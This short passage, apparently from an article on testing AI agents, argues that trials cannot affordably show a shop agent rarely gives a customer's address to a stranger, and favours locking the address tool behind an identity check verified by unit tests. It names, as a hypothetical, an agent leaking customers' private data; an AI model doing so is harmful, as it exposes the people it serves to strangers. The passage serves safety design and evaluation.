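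Some harms are so serious that no affordable number of trials can show they are rare enough. Suppose the shop will accept at most one conversation in 10,000 in which the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, it would need about 30,000 independent runs without a violation, which would cost roughly $55,000 at Kapoor and colleagues' average price. It would also need simulated strangers as persistent as real ones. The safer choice is to change the address tool so that it returns nothing until the identity check has succeeded. A programmer can then check that rule with a few unit tests, regardless of what the model does.
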